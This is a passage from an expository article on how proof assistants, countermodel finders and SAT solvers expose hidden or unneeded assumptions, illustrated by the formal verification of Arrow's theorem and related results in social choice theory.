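# Can Proof Assistants Catch Hidden Assumptions in Decision-Theoretic Arguments about AI Agents?

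## What does a proof assistant check, and what counts as a hidden assumption?

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the stated premises by fixed rules. Examples include Lean, Isabelle, Mizar and Rocq (formerly Coq). Mathematicians use them to verify theorems, and companies use them to check software.

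Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it may not know where each option will lead. AI safety researchers draw on it when they argue that a capable AI agent will behave as if it maximized some quantity, or that it will resist shutdown. Most of these arguments are written in ordinary prose with a few formulas, which makes it easy to leave an assumption unstated. A hidden assumption is one that an argument needs in order to be valid but does not state. An argument is valid if its conclusion holds in every case in which its premises hold, so a single case with true premises and a false conclusion, called a countermodel, shows that it is invalid. Whether a proof assistant can reveal hidden assumptions depends on what it checks.

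### Definitions, statements, proofs and the kernel

Formalization, the rewriting of an argument in a language that a proof assistant can check, starts with definitions. For arguments about choice the basic one is preference. Write x ≽ y for "the agent likes x at least as well as y". Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together give x ≽ z. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An act with an even chance of utility 10 and utility 0 has an expected utility of 5. (The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are the classic conditions under which preferences over gambles follow expected utility.)

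A formal definition has to state its assumptions explicitly. In *Theory Preferences*, an Isabelle file, Parsert and Kaliszyk define a preference as a set of options together with a relation, which is a set of pairs of options. Both members of each pair must belong to the set of options, and the relation must be transitive and rank every option at least as high as itself. The definition does not require completeness. The collection that contains the file, *First Welfare Theorem* (2021), adds completeness in a second definition, for what economists call rational preferences, and puts results about finite sets of options in a separate part.

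The statement and its proof come after the definitions. *Lean* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian, explains that a statement in Lean is a type, roughly a label for a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type. Users seldom build these objects by hand. They issue commands such as "split into cases" or "simplify", and Lean uses them to build the object.

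The kernel is the part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a proof, and its designers keep it small. Freer and Subramanian put Lean's at about 8,000 lines of code, while Wiedijk (2009), in *Formalizing Arrow's theorem*, counted 394 for HOL Light, another proof assistant. Everything else, including the commands and any AI system that writes proofs, only proposes proofs. The search for a proof can be unreliable because the kernel rechecks every step of the finished proof.

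According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, when Lean accepts a theorem, its kernel has checked a proof of the formal statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and the files it imports. An axiom is a statement that the user or the system adopts without proof. One command lists every axiom a theorem relies on. The list normally includes three standard axioms, and it also shows whether the proof uses the placeholder "sorry" to fill a gap. Any premise must therefore be in the statement, the definitions behind it, or the axioms. Readers can inspect these to find what a formal argument assumes, which is rarely possible with an essay.

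### SAT solvers and countermodel finders

Two other kinds of program often work alongside proof assistants. One is a SAT solver, which decides whether a set of yes-or-no constraints can all hold at once. For example, three options a, b and c give nine questions of the form "is x better than y?", counting each option against itself. The constraints might be that a is better than b, b is better than c, c is better than a, "better than" is transitive, and nothing is better than itself. The solver will find that no assignment of yes and no satisfies them all. If transitivity is removed, it will return an assignment that works. A SAT solver cannot reason directly about "every agent" or "every whole number". It settles only the finite list of constraints it is given, and a person has to argue separately that the list stands for something more general.

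A countermodel finder takes a general statement and looks for a case that refutes it. *Picking Nits* (Blanchette, 2025) describes how Nitpick, Isabelle's countermodel finder, uses a SAT solver to search domains of one element, then two, and so on, up to ten by default. Given the claim that a relation which ranks every option at least as high as itself must also be symmetric, Nitpick prints a case with two options, where the second is at least as good as the first but the first is not at least as good as the second. Other tools try concrete values. Given the claim that any two lists of numbers of equal length are equal, Lean's *Plausible* returns a list containing 0 and a list containing 1.

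When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement holds in every case it covers, even if there are infinitely many. A genuine countermodel refutes the statement just as conclusively. If Nitpick finds no countermodel, that is only weak evidence for the statement, because the smallest countermodel may be larger than any model Nitpick checked, or even infinite.

### An example: does the agent have a best option?

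A quick argument seems to show that an agent with complete and transitive preferences has an option it likes at least as well as every other. The agent starts with any option and moves to a better one whenever there is one. Transitivity prevents it from returning to an option it has left, so it eventually reaches a best option.

Let S be the set of options. The formal conclusion is that some b in S satisfies b ≽ y for every y in S. The proof's first step, "Start with any option", needs a member of S. Neither completeness nor transitivity guarantees one, so the proof assistant displays "S is non-empty" as an open goal. Suppose the formalizer adds that as a premise. If the chosen option b is not at least as good as some y, then y is better than b by completeness. Repeating this step gives a sequence of options, each better than all the earlier ones by transitivity. The argument then says that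 this climb ends "sooner or later", but that remains an open goal because the premises don't imply it.

The usual repair is induction on the number of options, and the induction rule for finite sets comes with a condition, namely a proof that S is finite. Once that premise is in place the argument goes through:

- If S has one option, that option is best.
- Suppose every set of n options has a best one, and take a set of n + 1. Put one option z aside and let b be the best of the rest. By completeness, b ≽ z or z ≽ b.
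- If b ≽ z, then b is best in the whole set. If z ≽ b, then b ≽ y for every remaining y, so transitivity gives z ≽ y, and z is best.

Induction of this kind covers every finite set but no infinite ones, for which the claim can fail. Suppose option n pays n dollars for every whole number n, and the agent prefers more money to less. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and the set is not empty, but there is no best option because option n + 1 always beats option n. A user can define this case in the proof assistant and prove these facts about it, which shows that the claim they were stuck trying to prove is false.

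The automatic tool Nitpick should return the empty set almost at once, since nothing in the original premises excludes it. It can't find the dollar example, because the claim is true in every finite, non-empty domain, and those are the domains Nitpick searches. Blanchette explains that for an infinite type such as the whole numbers, Nitpick works with a finite portion and treats everything beyond it as undefined. It can therefore never confirm that every option has a better one, because the number after the last one in the portion is undefined.

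Sledgehammer, a tool that runs automatic provers on an Isabelle user's current goal, comes closer. *Hammering Away* (Blanchette, Desharnais and colleagues, 2025) documents an option, off by default, that guesses premises that would suffice to prove the goal. In the message introducing the option to Isabelle's developers, Blanchette tried it on a lemma about converting a set into a multiset (a finite collection that counts repeats) and back. The lemma fails for infinite sets, and the program printed "Candidate missing assumption: finite A", the same premise that the best-option claim lacks. The guesses are rough, though. For the equation x − y + y = x over the natural numbers, where 2 − 5 counts as 0, the tool proposed y < x, although y ≤ x is enough. Blanchette conceded that the search sometimes never generates the desired premise.

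Assuming finitely many options is also stronger than necessary for the claim. If option n pays 1/n dollars, starting from n = 1, there are infinitely many options, and the first is the best. It is enough to assume that there is no endless chain of better and better options. A stuck proof shows where an argument needs something more, but a person still has to decide what to add, and different additions give claims about different agents.

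### Six defects

Six kinds of defect matter for arguments about agents: a missing case, an unstated premise (such as the finiteness premise above), a word with two readings, inconsistent premises, an unneeded premise, and a model that does not fit the world. Only some of these are hidden assumptions in the strict sense, and proof assistants help much more with some than with others.

A missing case is a situation that the premises allow and the proof does not cover, although the conclusion still holds in it. Wiedijk found one while using Mizar to formalize a published proof of Arrow's theorem, a result about voting rules. One step moved an option c above an option a without establishing that they were different options. The repair was easy, but Wiedijk had not expected to need it. The best-option argument has a similar tiny gap. When S has a single option b, the formal conclusion includes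 b ≽ b, which follows from completeness only if "any two options" covers an option paired with itself. In both examples, the gap shows up when the formal proof gets stuck. A kernel does not accept a proof that skips a case, so formalization will reveal a missing case if the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it matches the intended meaning of the informal argument.

A proof gets stuck when a premise is missing, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the stated premises, but it can also get stuck because the formalizer has overlooked a clever step. A countermodel, in which the stated premises hold and the conclusion is false, shows that a premise is missing. Failed proofs do find real errors. Freer and Subramanian report that statements nobody could prove about a Lean model of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, exposed four bugs that testing had missed. However, a library's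 conventions can hide a missing assumption. Lean sets x/0 to 0, for example, so a conditional probability defined as a quotient comes out as 0 when the condition has probability zero.

Ambiguous words are harder to catch, because a proof assistant checks only the formal definition someone has chosen for the word. "Best option" can mean an option at least as good as every other, or an option that no other beats. The two readings are equivalent when preferences are complete. But if an agent has only two options and cannot compare them, so that it neither prefers one nor is indifferent, both are best in the second sense and neither is in the first. A formalizer who writes down both readings and tries to prove them equivalent will get stuck without completeness, and Nitpick needs only two elements to find a counterexample. But someone has to suspect the ambiguity, or else pick the wrong reading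 and see the proof fail. The latter happened to Wiedijk, whose first reading of "the group respects unanimity" made Arrow's theorem false. If an argument uses one reading in its premises and the other in its conclusion, formalizing it forces the author to choose, because a symbol has the same definition throughout.

A proof from inconsistent premises goes through suspiciously easily, because anything follows from a contradiction. The resulting theorem is vacuous, meaning that it is true only because nothing satisfies its premises. In the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, for example, Lean accepts a proof that p is odd from the premises that p is prime and that p equals 4. The same problem arises if we assume that an agent prefers more money, that its options include ever larger amounts of money, and that it has a best option. These premises contradict each other, so we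 can prove both that the agent obeys every shutdown order and that it obeys none.

To test whether the premises are consistent, one can try to prove a contradiction from them alone. Blanchette also recommends asking Nitpick to refute the statement "False". Nitpick can do this only by constructing a case in which all the premises hold, which shows that they are consistent. Failure to find such a case is only a warning, and hardly even that when the premises require infinitely many options. Sledgehammer's guesses can also reveal a mistake by accident. In reply to Blanchette, Tobias Nipkow, one of Isabelle's creators, described realizing that the goal was wrong when Sledgehammer suggested that a list be one item longer than itself.

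An unneeded premise doesn't make an argument invalid, but it makes the conclusion appear to depend on more than it does. Agnew (2022), in *checking a proof uses all its assumptions*, gives the standard mathematical example: a proof about groups that never uses inverses also holds for monoids, a wider class of structures that may lack them. Similarly, suppose an author assumes complete preferences but only wants to show that there is an option no other beats. Transitivity is enough to show this for a finite, non-empty set of options, so an objection to completeness does not undermine the conclusion.

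Tools can report unneeded premises. Mizar has a utility that points out references a proof can do without, Lean has a check for unused arguments, and Isabelle's *HOL Specific* documents a command that looks for superfluous assumptions by testing. Lean's check can miss some. In *unused argument linter*, Gouëzel (2025) describes a lemma with a plainly unused premise that triggered no warning, and other users suspected that an automatic command had referred to the premise without needing it. A deeper limit is that a report on one proof doesn't show whether another proof could avoid the premise. If the author proves the weaker claim by first finding an option at least as good as all others, the proof uses completeness, and no warning appears.

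A proof assistant cannot detect that a model does not fit the world. Its kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, and even a faithful, consistent statement with a correct proof may describe no agent that anyone will build. We need experiment and argument to determine whether a trained AI system has anything like complete preferences, or keeps the same ones from one day to the next. Formalization helps here only by listing the assumptions, so that people can compare each one with an actual system.

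## What did computer-checking Arrow's theorem bring to light?

Arrow's theorem concerns combining several people's preferences into one preference for the group. Kenneth Arrow published it in 1950, and economists have since found many shorter proofs. It was one of the first results about preferences to be checked with a proof assistant. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, describes two formalizations in Isabelle, the first from 2002, and Wiedijk independently formalized one of the same proofs in Mizar. Both recorded where the published argument did not work as written, so their work shows what formalization can find in proofs that many people had already read and accepted.

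### The theorem

A group has to rank a set of alternatives, such as candidates or policies. Each member, or voter, has a ranking, which is a complete and transitive preference relation that may contain ties. A profile is a list of everyone's rankings. A social welfare function is a rule that turns every profile into one ranking for the group. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that meet two conditions:

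- Unanimity: if every voter prefers a to b, the group prefers a to b.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every voter ranks a against b the same way in two profiles (a higher, b higher, or a tie), then the group also ranks a against b the same way in both.

A voter is a dictator if, whenever that voter strictly prefers a to b, the group does too, regardless of the other voters' preferences. According to Arrow's theorem, if there are at least three alternatives and finitely many voters, every social welfare function that meets the two conditions has a dictator.

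Majority voting on each pair of alternatives meets both conditions but does not always produce a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the standard example of three voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a voter's ranking, always produces a ranking but violates independence. Suppose first place earns two points and second place one, and two voters have the rankings ABC and BAC. Then A and B tie with three points each. If the first voter moves C above B, B drops to two points and the group now prefers A to B, even though neither voter has changed their mind about A and B.

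The theorem depends partly on the definition of a social welfare function, which requires the rule to accept every possible profile and return a complete and transitive ranking. The encyclopedia entry lists these requirements as two further conditions and notes that Arrow built the second into the definition.

### The pivotal-voter proof

Both formalizers checked the first proof in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos 2005), working from a 2001 version of the paper. Nipkow had tried to formalize the third proof and turned to the first when that failed. The first proof has four steps.

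1. Suppose every voter puts b either at the very top or at the very bottom. Then the group does too. If not, the group has a ≽ b and b ≽ c for some a and c. Let every voter move c above a. They can do this without changing how a or c compares with b, because b is at one end of every ranking. By independence the group still has a ≽ b and b ≽ c, so a ≽ c by transitivity. But everyone now prefers c to a, so by unanimity the group does as well, which is a contradiction.
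2. Some voter is pivotal for b. Start with b at the bottom of every ranking, and so, by unanimity, at the bottom of the group's. Let the voters move b to the top one after another. When all have done so, b is at the top of the group ranking, and by step 1 it is never in between. So the move of some voter n takes b from the bottom of the group ranking to the top.
3. This voter n dictates between any two alternatives a and c other than b. Suppose n prefers a to c. Put b between them in n's ranking, at the top for everyone who moved before n, and at the bottom for everyone who moved after. All voters now compare a with b as they did just before n's move, when b was at the bottom for the group, so the group prefers a to b. They compare b with c as they did just after n's move, so the group prefers b to c. By transitivity it prefers a to c, and by independence the position of b made no difference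 to that.
4. The same voter dictates between b and any other alternative a. Take a third alternative c. By steps 2 and 3, some voter m is pivotal for c and therefore dictates between a and b. But n's move in step 2 reversed the group's ranking of a and b while everyone else's ranking stayed the same. Only a dictator over that pair could do this, so m is n.

### Gaps in the published proofs

The missing case that surprised Wiedijk is in step 1. If b is neither at the top nor at the bottom for the group, then some a has a ≽ b and some c has b ≽ c, both different from b. But a and c may be the same alternative, tied with b, and nobody can move an alternative above itself. Nipkow found the same gap, and both closed it with a third alternative d. By completeness, d ≽ b or b ≽ d, so d can replace either a or c. The case matters because with only two alternatives there is no d, and step 1 is false.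 For example, if half the voters prefer a and half prefer b, majority voting produces a tie, although b is at one end of every voter's ranking.

Geanakoplos's third proof had larger gaps. It relies on a lemma that the group decides every pair of alternatives in the same way. If no voter has ties, and each voter ranks x against y in one profile as they rank a against b in another, then the group ranks x against y in the first profile as it ranks a against b in the second. To prove this, Geanakoplos places x just above a and y just below b in every ranking. The group then prefers x to a and b to y by unanimity, so if it weakly prefers a to b, it prefers x to y.

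That construction works if the two pairs have no members in common, or have the same first member or the same second member. It fails if x is b or y is a, because putting b just above a changes the comparison that was supposed to stay fixed. The 2001 version omitted these cases. It also did not make clear that the lemma is about two profiles, and Nipkow emailed Geanakoplos about both problems in July 2002.

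The 2005 version names both profiles and adds an argument for the swapped pair, (b, a), reached from (a, b) through (a, c) and (b, c). Geanakoplos writes that this is all that remains, but the case list still omits (b, c) and (c, a). Nipkow worked this out "After a lot of head-scratching and with the help of Isabelle". The first two steps of Geanakoplos's chain already fill one gap by leading from (a, b) to (b, c), and a similar route through (c, b) fills the other by leading to (c, a).

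Noam Nisan's chapter in the 2007 textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory* follows the same proof and assumes "without loss of generality" that x is not b. When Nipkow asked how this covers the swapped pair, Nisan replied that the swapped pair cannot occur, because no voter can prefer a to b exactly when they prefer b to a. This is true within a single profile, but the lemma compares two profiles, and a voter can rank a and b differently in each. The rest of Nisan's argument also fails when y is a. A formal statement gives the two profiles different names, P and P′, so the kernel would have rejected this mistake.

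### Two readings of unanimity, and two of independence

Formalization also exposed ambiguities in the statement of the theorem. Wiedijk first took unanimity to mean that if every voter finds b at least as good as a, then so does the group. The theorem is false under this reading. One counterexample is a group that is indifferent between all alternatives, whatever the voters prefer. It always finds b at least as good as a, so it satisfies this version of unanimity, and it satisfies independence because its ranking never changes. But it has no dictator, because the group never shares any voter's strict preference.

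Wiedijk was surprised to find that neither reading implies the other. The always-indifferent group satisfies the weak reading but not the strict one. A group that follows a single voter and breaks that voter's ties in alphabetical order satisfies the strict reading but violates the weak one. If everyone is indifferent between a and b, then everyone finds b at least as good as a, but the group prefers a.

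Independence is also ambiguous when voters can have ties. The standard condition applies to two profiles only if every voter ranks a and b the same way in both. Under a shorter formula, if the same voters prefer a to b in both profiles, the group must prefer a to b in both or in neither. This formula doesn't distinguish a tie from a preference for b, so it applies to more pairs of profiles and fewer rules satisfy it. Assuming it therefore makes the theorem weaker, although Wiedijk, who considered it, wrote that it would make the theorem stronger.

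Nipkow's first formalization allows ties and uses the shorter formula. This leaves out some rules that Arrow's theorem covers. Suppose the first voter decides, and the second voter decides whenever the first is indifferent. This rule satisfies unanimity and the standard independence condition, and the first voter is a dictator, just as the theorem predicts. But it violates the shorter formula:

- If the first voter is indifferent between a and b and the second prefers a, the group prefers a.
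- If the first voter then comes to prefer b, the second voter is still the only one who prefers a to b, but the group now prefers b.

Nipkow's formal theorem therefore does not cover this rule, although Nipkow presents the formula as a direct rendering of the informal condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an equivalent formula a mistake if it is meant to express Arrow's condition. Isabelle could not reveal the difference, because the proof is correct for the statement that Nipkow wrote. The difference matters little here, because Wiedijk checked the same proof with the standard condition, and Gammie (2026), in *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem*, used that condition to check an older proof by Amartya Sen. Nipkow's second formalization also does not allow ties, and without ties the two formulas are equivalent.

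The word "dictator" caused a similar problem. Nipkow and Wiedijk both introduce the theorem in prose by saying that the group's ranking is always the dictator's. Wiedijk later noticed that the proof shows less than this when ties are possible. The dictator can force alternatives "apart, but not together", meaning that the group must adopt the dictator's strict preferences but not the dictator's ties. In the two-voter rule above, for example, the second voter can break the first voter's ties.

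Under the shorter independence formula, however, the group must copy the dictator's ties. Suppose the dictator is indifferent between a and b but the group prefers a. If the dictator comes to prefer b and nobody else changes, the same voters as before prefer a to b, so by the shorter formula the group must still prefer a. This is a contradiction, because the group must prefer b whenever the dictator does. Nipkow's first theorem thus combines the more demanding premise with the weaker conclusion.

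### Which premises does the theorem need?

Every step of a Mizar proof has to name the earlier facts it relies on. Once Mizar's utilities had confirmed that no reference was superfluous, Wiedijk could therefore search for the premise that there are at least three alternatives, and he found three uses of it. The first is in the missing case in step 1, where a third alternative d replaces a or c. The second is in step 2, where the proof needs only two alternatives, because a lone alternative is both top and bottom and cannot move. Wiedijk thought a more careful argument could avoid this use. The third is in step 4, which compares b with a through a third alternative.

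Arrow's theorem is trivially true for one alternative, because nobody can have a strict preference and so every voter counts as a dictator. With two alternatives and at least two voters it is false, since majority voting satisfies every condition.

A checked theorem can still contain unneeded premises. Gammie's version assumes at least two voters, but the proof uses this only to show that there is at least one. The theorem also holds with one voter, because unanimity makes that voter a dictator.

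Geanakoplos also assumes that the set of alternatives is finite, which Nipkow found unnecessary. Nipkow's first formalization did use this assumption. It represented each ranking by a utility function and moved an alternative to the top by giving it one more than the highest utility in the ranking, but an infinite set of utilities may have no highest member. The second formalization represented rankings as relations instead and didn't need the assumption.

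Dropping the assumption that there are finitely many alternatives raised one new problem. The proof starts from some strict ranking of all the alternatives, and it is not obvious that every infinite set has one. Nipkow used the well-ordering theorem, which guarantees a strict ranking for every set, but suspected that this was stronger than necessary. He was right, because if a set had no strict ranking, there would be no profiles, and every voter would trivially be a dictator.

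The premise that there are finitely many voters is different, because the theorem is false without it. Step 2 goes through the voters one at a time, and Nipkow formalized it as an induction on the number who still have b at the bottom. If there is a voter for every whole number, infinitely many voters still have b at the bottom after each move. The group's ranking can then keep b at the bottom throughout, so no voter is pivotal.

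Peter Fishburn in 1970 and Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, proved that infinite societies do have rules that satisfy both conditions without a dictator. The idea is to decide which sets of voters are "winning", subject to four requirements:

- The set of all voters wins, and the empty set does not.
- Any set that contains a winning set also wins.
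- The voters whom two winning sets have in common form a winning set.
- For any set of voters, either that set wins or the set of all the other voters does.

Mathematicians call such a collection of sets an ultrafilter. The group ranks a at least as high as b if the voters who do so form a winning set. Unanimity and independence follow easily. The fourth requirement makes the group's ranking complete, and the third makes it transitive. If everyone in one winning set has a ≽ b and everyone in another has b ≽ c, then the voters in both sets have a ≽ c, and by the third requirement they also form a winning set. Majorities do not satisfy the third requirement, which is why majority voting can produce a cycle. In the example with three voters, two prefer A to B and two prefer B to C, but only one voter is in both majorities.

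A voter is a dictator under such a rule exactly when that voter wins alone. Suppose nobody does. Then for each voter, the set of all the others wins. If there are finitely many voters, the third requirement implies that the intersection of these sets also wins. But the intersection is empty, and the empty set does not win. So a finite society must have a dictator. This argument does not work for an infinite society, and the axiom of choice implies that there are ultrafilters in which no finite set wins.

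The online exposition *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* explains that ultrafilters give all the rules that satisfy the two conditions when there are at least three alternatives and no voter ranks any two as tied. The early existence proofs did not construct an example, but Mihara later gave a concrete one in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*. These rules are hardly democratic, since a vanishingly small group can dictate in a society that Kirman and Sondermann modelled as a continuum.

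Wiedijk nevertheless writes that one can drop the finiteness condition on the voters, the alternatives or both without affecting the theorem. Only the condition on the alternatives can be dropped. The formal theorem in the same article includes both conditions, so the mistake is confined to the surrounding prose, which no program checked. Had Wiedijk tried to prove the general claim in Mizar, the proof would have failed. A tool like Nitpick could not have found a countermodel to show why, because every countermodel has infinitely many voters.

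The same error appears elsewhere. In 1979 the logician Richard Routley published a generalization of Arrow's theorem to infinite populations. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (Holliday, Norman and Pacuit, 2021) reports that a counterexample disproved it. Gammie's comments still contain the claim that Routley relaxes the finiteness condition "with some fancier set theory".

### Were the standard proofs invalid?

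Routley's article also claimed, in a passage Nipkow quotes, that the standard textbook proofs of Arrow's theorem were invalid, and so were Arrow's originals. Few people noticed this claim. When Nipkow looked, Google Scholar listed three citations of Routley's article and more than 5,000 of Arrow's book.

Routley was right about Arrow, since Holliday and colleagues report that a counterexample disproved Arrow's original statement of the theorem for more than three candidates. Arrow restated the conditions in the 1963 second edition of his book.

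The evidence on textbook proofs is less clear. Nipkow and Wiedijk both concluded that Geanakoplos's first proof contains omissions but no real error. That does not answer Routley's charge, which was made long before the proof appeared. Gammie's work is more relevant because it follows the proof in Sen's 1970 book, in what Gammie describes as a fairly literal encoding. In the comments, Gammie complains of tedium, especially in spelling out Sen's appeals to independence, but mentions no gap in the argument for Arrow's theorem. At least one textbook proof from before 1979 therefore seems to have been sound.

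The third proof comes closer to what Routley had in mind. As printed in 2001 and 2005, and in Nisan's chapter, it doesn't establish its main lemma, because its method fails in the cases it omits. A strict logician could call the proof invalid. But the lemma still follows from the stated premises in those cases, so the theorem needed no new assumption. Of the defects in this history, only the one in Arrow's original statement was a hidden assumption in the strict sense, and economists found it with a counterexample in 1957, long before anyone formalized the theorem.

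### From rankings to winners

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the counterpart of Arrow's theorem for rules that pick one winner from each profile. Such a rule is manipulable if some voter can get a winner they like better by reporting a false ranking. Under the theorem, if at least three alternatives can win and the rule is not manipulable, some voter is a dictator, meaning that their favourite always wins.

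Nipkow derived this from Arrow's theorem in Isabelle, roughly following Nisan and assuming rankings without ties. The derivation turns the winner-picking rule f into a social welfare function, which compares a with b by moving both to the top of every ranking, without changing any voter's order between them, and checking which one f picks. This relies on two lemmas. By the monotonicity lemma, the winner remains the winner if no voter lowers it relative to any other alternative. By the other lemma, f picks a member of a set S if every voter puts the members of S at the top.

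It follows that f picks a or b whenever both are at the top, so one always beats the other. To see that the comparisons are transitive, suppose b beats a and c beats b, and move all three to the top. If f picked a, then by monotonicity a would beat b, contradicting the first assumption. If f picked b, then b would beat c, contradicting the second. So f picks c, and by monotonicity c beats a. Similar arguments establish unanimity and independence. By Arrow's theorem, the group ranking then has a dictator, and by monotonicity f always picks that dictator's favourite.

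Nipkow found several omissions in Nisan's version. The lemma about S needs S to be non-empty. The definition of the group ranking has to exclude comparing an alternative with itself, because otherwise each alternative would beat itself. Nisan called the last step "obvious", but Nipkow saw no way to do it without monotonicity, which Nisan's text would have had to prove again there by another induction. The derivation was also only 20% shorter than Nipkow's direct proofs of Arrow's theorem. The two theorems are commonly described as equivalent, but this is a reason to doubt that description if "equivalent" means that each follows easily from the other.

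Work in Lean has moved on to particular voting methods. Souther (2021) announced a Lean formalization of Arrow's theorem, done with Benjamin Davidson, in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. That same year, Holliday and colleagues released a framework in which voters and candidates can join or leave an election. They tested it on Split Cycle, a voting method that Holliday and Pacuit had proposed. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. In Split Cycle, x defeats y if this margin is positive and larger than the smallest margin in every majority cycle that contains both, and the undefeated candidates win.

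The formalization revealed that some definitions in a draft paper lacked assumptions, such as that certain sets are non-empty, and Holliday and Pacuit corrected the definitions. It also showed that one of the draft's prominent assumptions, that every voter ranks the candidates in a strict order, was stronger than any of the formalized proofs needed. Most needed only that no voter prefers x to y and also y to x.

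The exception was the Pareto principle, under which y cannot win if every voter prefers x to y. Its proof requires that no individual voter's preferences form a cycle. Suppose every voter prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The three margins are then equal, so none exceeds the smallest in the cycle. No candidate defeats another, so y is among the winners even though every voter prefers x to y.

The assumption of strict rankings, in which every voter ranks all the candidates without ties, also makes the margin the natural measure of how strongly a majority prefers one candidate to another. Without that assumption, rival measures, such as counting only the votes for the winning side, can give different results. Lean can show that a proof never uses an assumption, but the assumption may still be the reason for choosing one definition over another.

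## How do SAT solvers show which principles cannot hold together?

Nipkow, Wiedijk and Gammie all started from proofs that economists had already written, but a SAT solver doesn't need an existing proof. The user supplies the principles that a rule should satisfy, and the solver either returns a rule that satisfies them or reports that none exists. Arrow's theorem covers any number of voters and alternatives, while a solver can handle only fixed numbers of both. Tang and Lin (2009), in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow’s and other impossibility theorems*, got around this limit by proving by hand that the theorem holds in general if it holds for two voters and three alternatives, then using a computer to prove that case.

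### Reducing Arrow's theorem to a small case

Tang and Lin assume that no ranking, including the group's, contains ties. A rule is acceptable here if it satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator. Their two lemmas show that an acceptable rule for a larger case would yield one for a smaller case. So if no acceptable rule exists for two voters and three alternatives, none exists for larger numbers.

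One lemma removes an alternative. Take an acceptable rule for at least four alternatives and choose one to leave out. To rank the others, put the omitted alternative at the bottom of every voter's ranking, apply the rule, and delete the omitted alternative from the result. The smaller rule satisfies unanimity and independence, but it could have a dictator even though the original rule has none. Tang and Lin show that some choice of omitted alternative avoids this:

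- Suppose that omitting b makes voter 1 a dictator over the rest. Voter 1 is not a dictator in the original rule, so there is a profile in which voter 1 prefers some c to some d and the group prefers d to c.
- Instead of b, omit an alternative e that is none of b, c and d. By independence, the position of e makes no difference to how the group ranks c and d, so voter 1 is not a dictator in this smaller rule.
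- Nobody else is a dictator in it either. At least two alternatives remain besides b and e, and voter 1 decides between those.

The other lemma removes one voter from a group of at least three. It makes one voter copy another, so the rule needs one fewer ranking. Again, the only difficulty is that the smaller rule may have a dictator. Tang and Lin suppose that every choice of who copies whom produces a dictator, and derive a contradiction case by case. They use the fact that among any three voters, at least two agree about any given pair of alternatives.

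### The small case as a list of constraints

Three alternatives have 6 strict rankings, so two voters have 6 × 6 = 36 profiles. A rule assigns one of the 6 rankings to each profile, so there are 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, possible rules. A computer checking a billion rules per second would need more than 300 billion years to check them all.

A solver avoids going through the rules one by one. A compact way to describe the problem uses one yes-or-no variable for each profile and each ordered pair of alternatives. The variable g(P, a, b) means "at profile P, the group ranks a above b". With 36 profiles and 6 ordered pairs there are 216 variables. Each constraint is a clause, a list of statements of which at least one must be true. Let P be the profile in which voter 1 has the ranking abc and voter 2 has bca, and let Q be the profile with acb and cba. Typical clauses are:

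- Unanimity: g(P, b, c). Both voters prefer b to c at P.
- Independence: not g(P, a, b), or g(Q, a, b). Each voter ranks a against b the same way at P as at Q.
- Transitivity: not g(P, a, b), or not g(P, b, c), or g(P, a, c).

Other clauses make the group rank each pair in exactly one order at each profile. For each voter, one long clause lists every way the group could depart from that voter's rankings and requires at least one of them to occur, so no voter can be a dictator. The whole description takes 2,216 clauses. Tang and Lin's file was much larger, with 35,973 variables and 106,354 clauses, partly because it also used variables for the voters' preferences. The solver still refuted it in less than a second.

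A solver tries a value for one variable and follows the consequences. Suppose it tries "yes" for g(P, a, b), so the group ranks a above b at P. Voter 1 prefers a to b and voter 2 prefers b to a, so voter 1 has prevailed. The unanimity clause gives g(P, b, c), and the transitivity clause then gives g(P, a, c). Voter 2 prefers c to a at P, so voter 1 has also prevailed over a and c. By independence, voter 1 prevails in every profile in which the two voters disagree in the same way about either pair. A few more such steps extend the result to every pair, which makes voter 1 a dictator and violates one of the long clauses. If the solver tries "no" instead, the group ranks b above a, and the same reasoning makes voter 2 a dictator, so both values fail and no acceptable rule exists.

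This argument shows that the small case is easy enough to settle by hand. In their tutorial and survey *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, Geist and Peters note that the lemmas are harder than the small case in Tang and Lin's proof, while the reverse is true in most later work.

The computer was more useful for exploring variations. Tang and Lin wrote a second program that lists every rule satisfying a given set of principles. With unanimity and independence, it found two rules, both dictatorships. With independence alone, it found only 94 of the 10²⁸ possible rules. Two of these always copy one voter's ranking, two always reverse one voter's ranking, and six ignore the voters. The other 84 switch between two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring alternatives. Tang and Lin concluded that independence by itself accounts for most of the impossibility, and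 they proved a general theorem to that effect.

### Turning a contradiction into a readable proof

An "unsatisfiable" result doesn't show which principles clash or why, so researchers extract a minimal unsatisfiable set. This is a set of clauses that cannot all be true together but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed.

Geist and Peters illustrate this with rules that pick one winner from three candidates for three voters. They impose two principles. By the majority criterion, a candidate whom at least two of the three voters rank first must win. By strategyproofness, no voter can gain by reporting a false ranking. Endriss (2023), in *Automated Reasoning for Social Choice Theory*, wrote the problem out as 12,696 clauses and extracted a minimal set of only seven. They centre on the profile in which voter 1 has the ranking bac, voter 2 has cba and voter 3 has acb. One clause requires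 that a, b or c wins there. The other six translate into three short arguments:

- If a wins, voter 2 can report bac. Then b wins by majority, and voter 2 prefers b to a.
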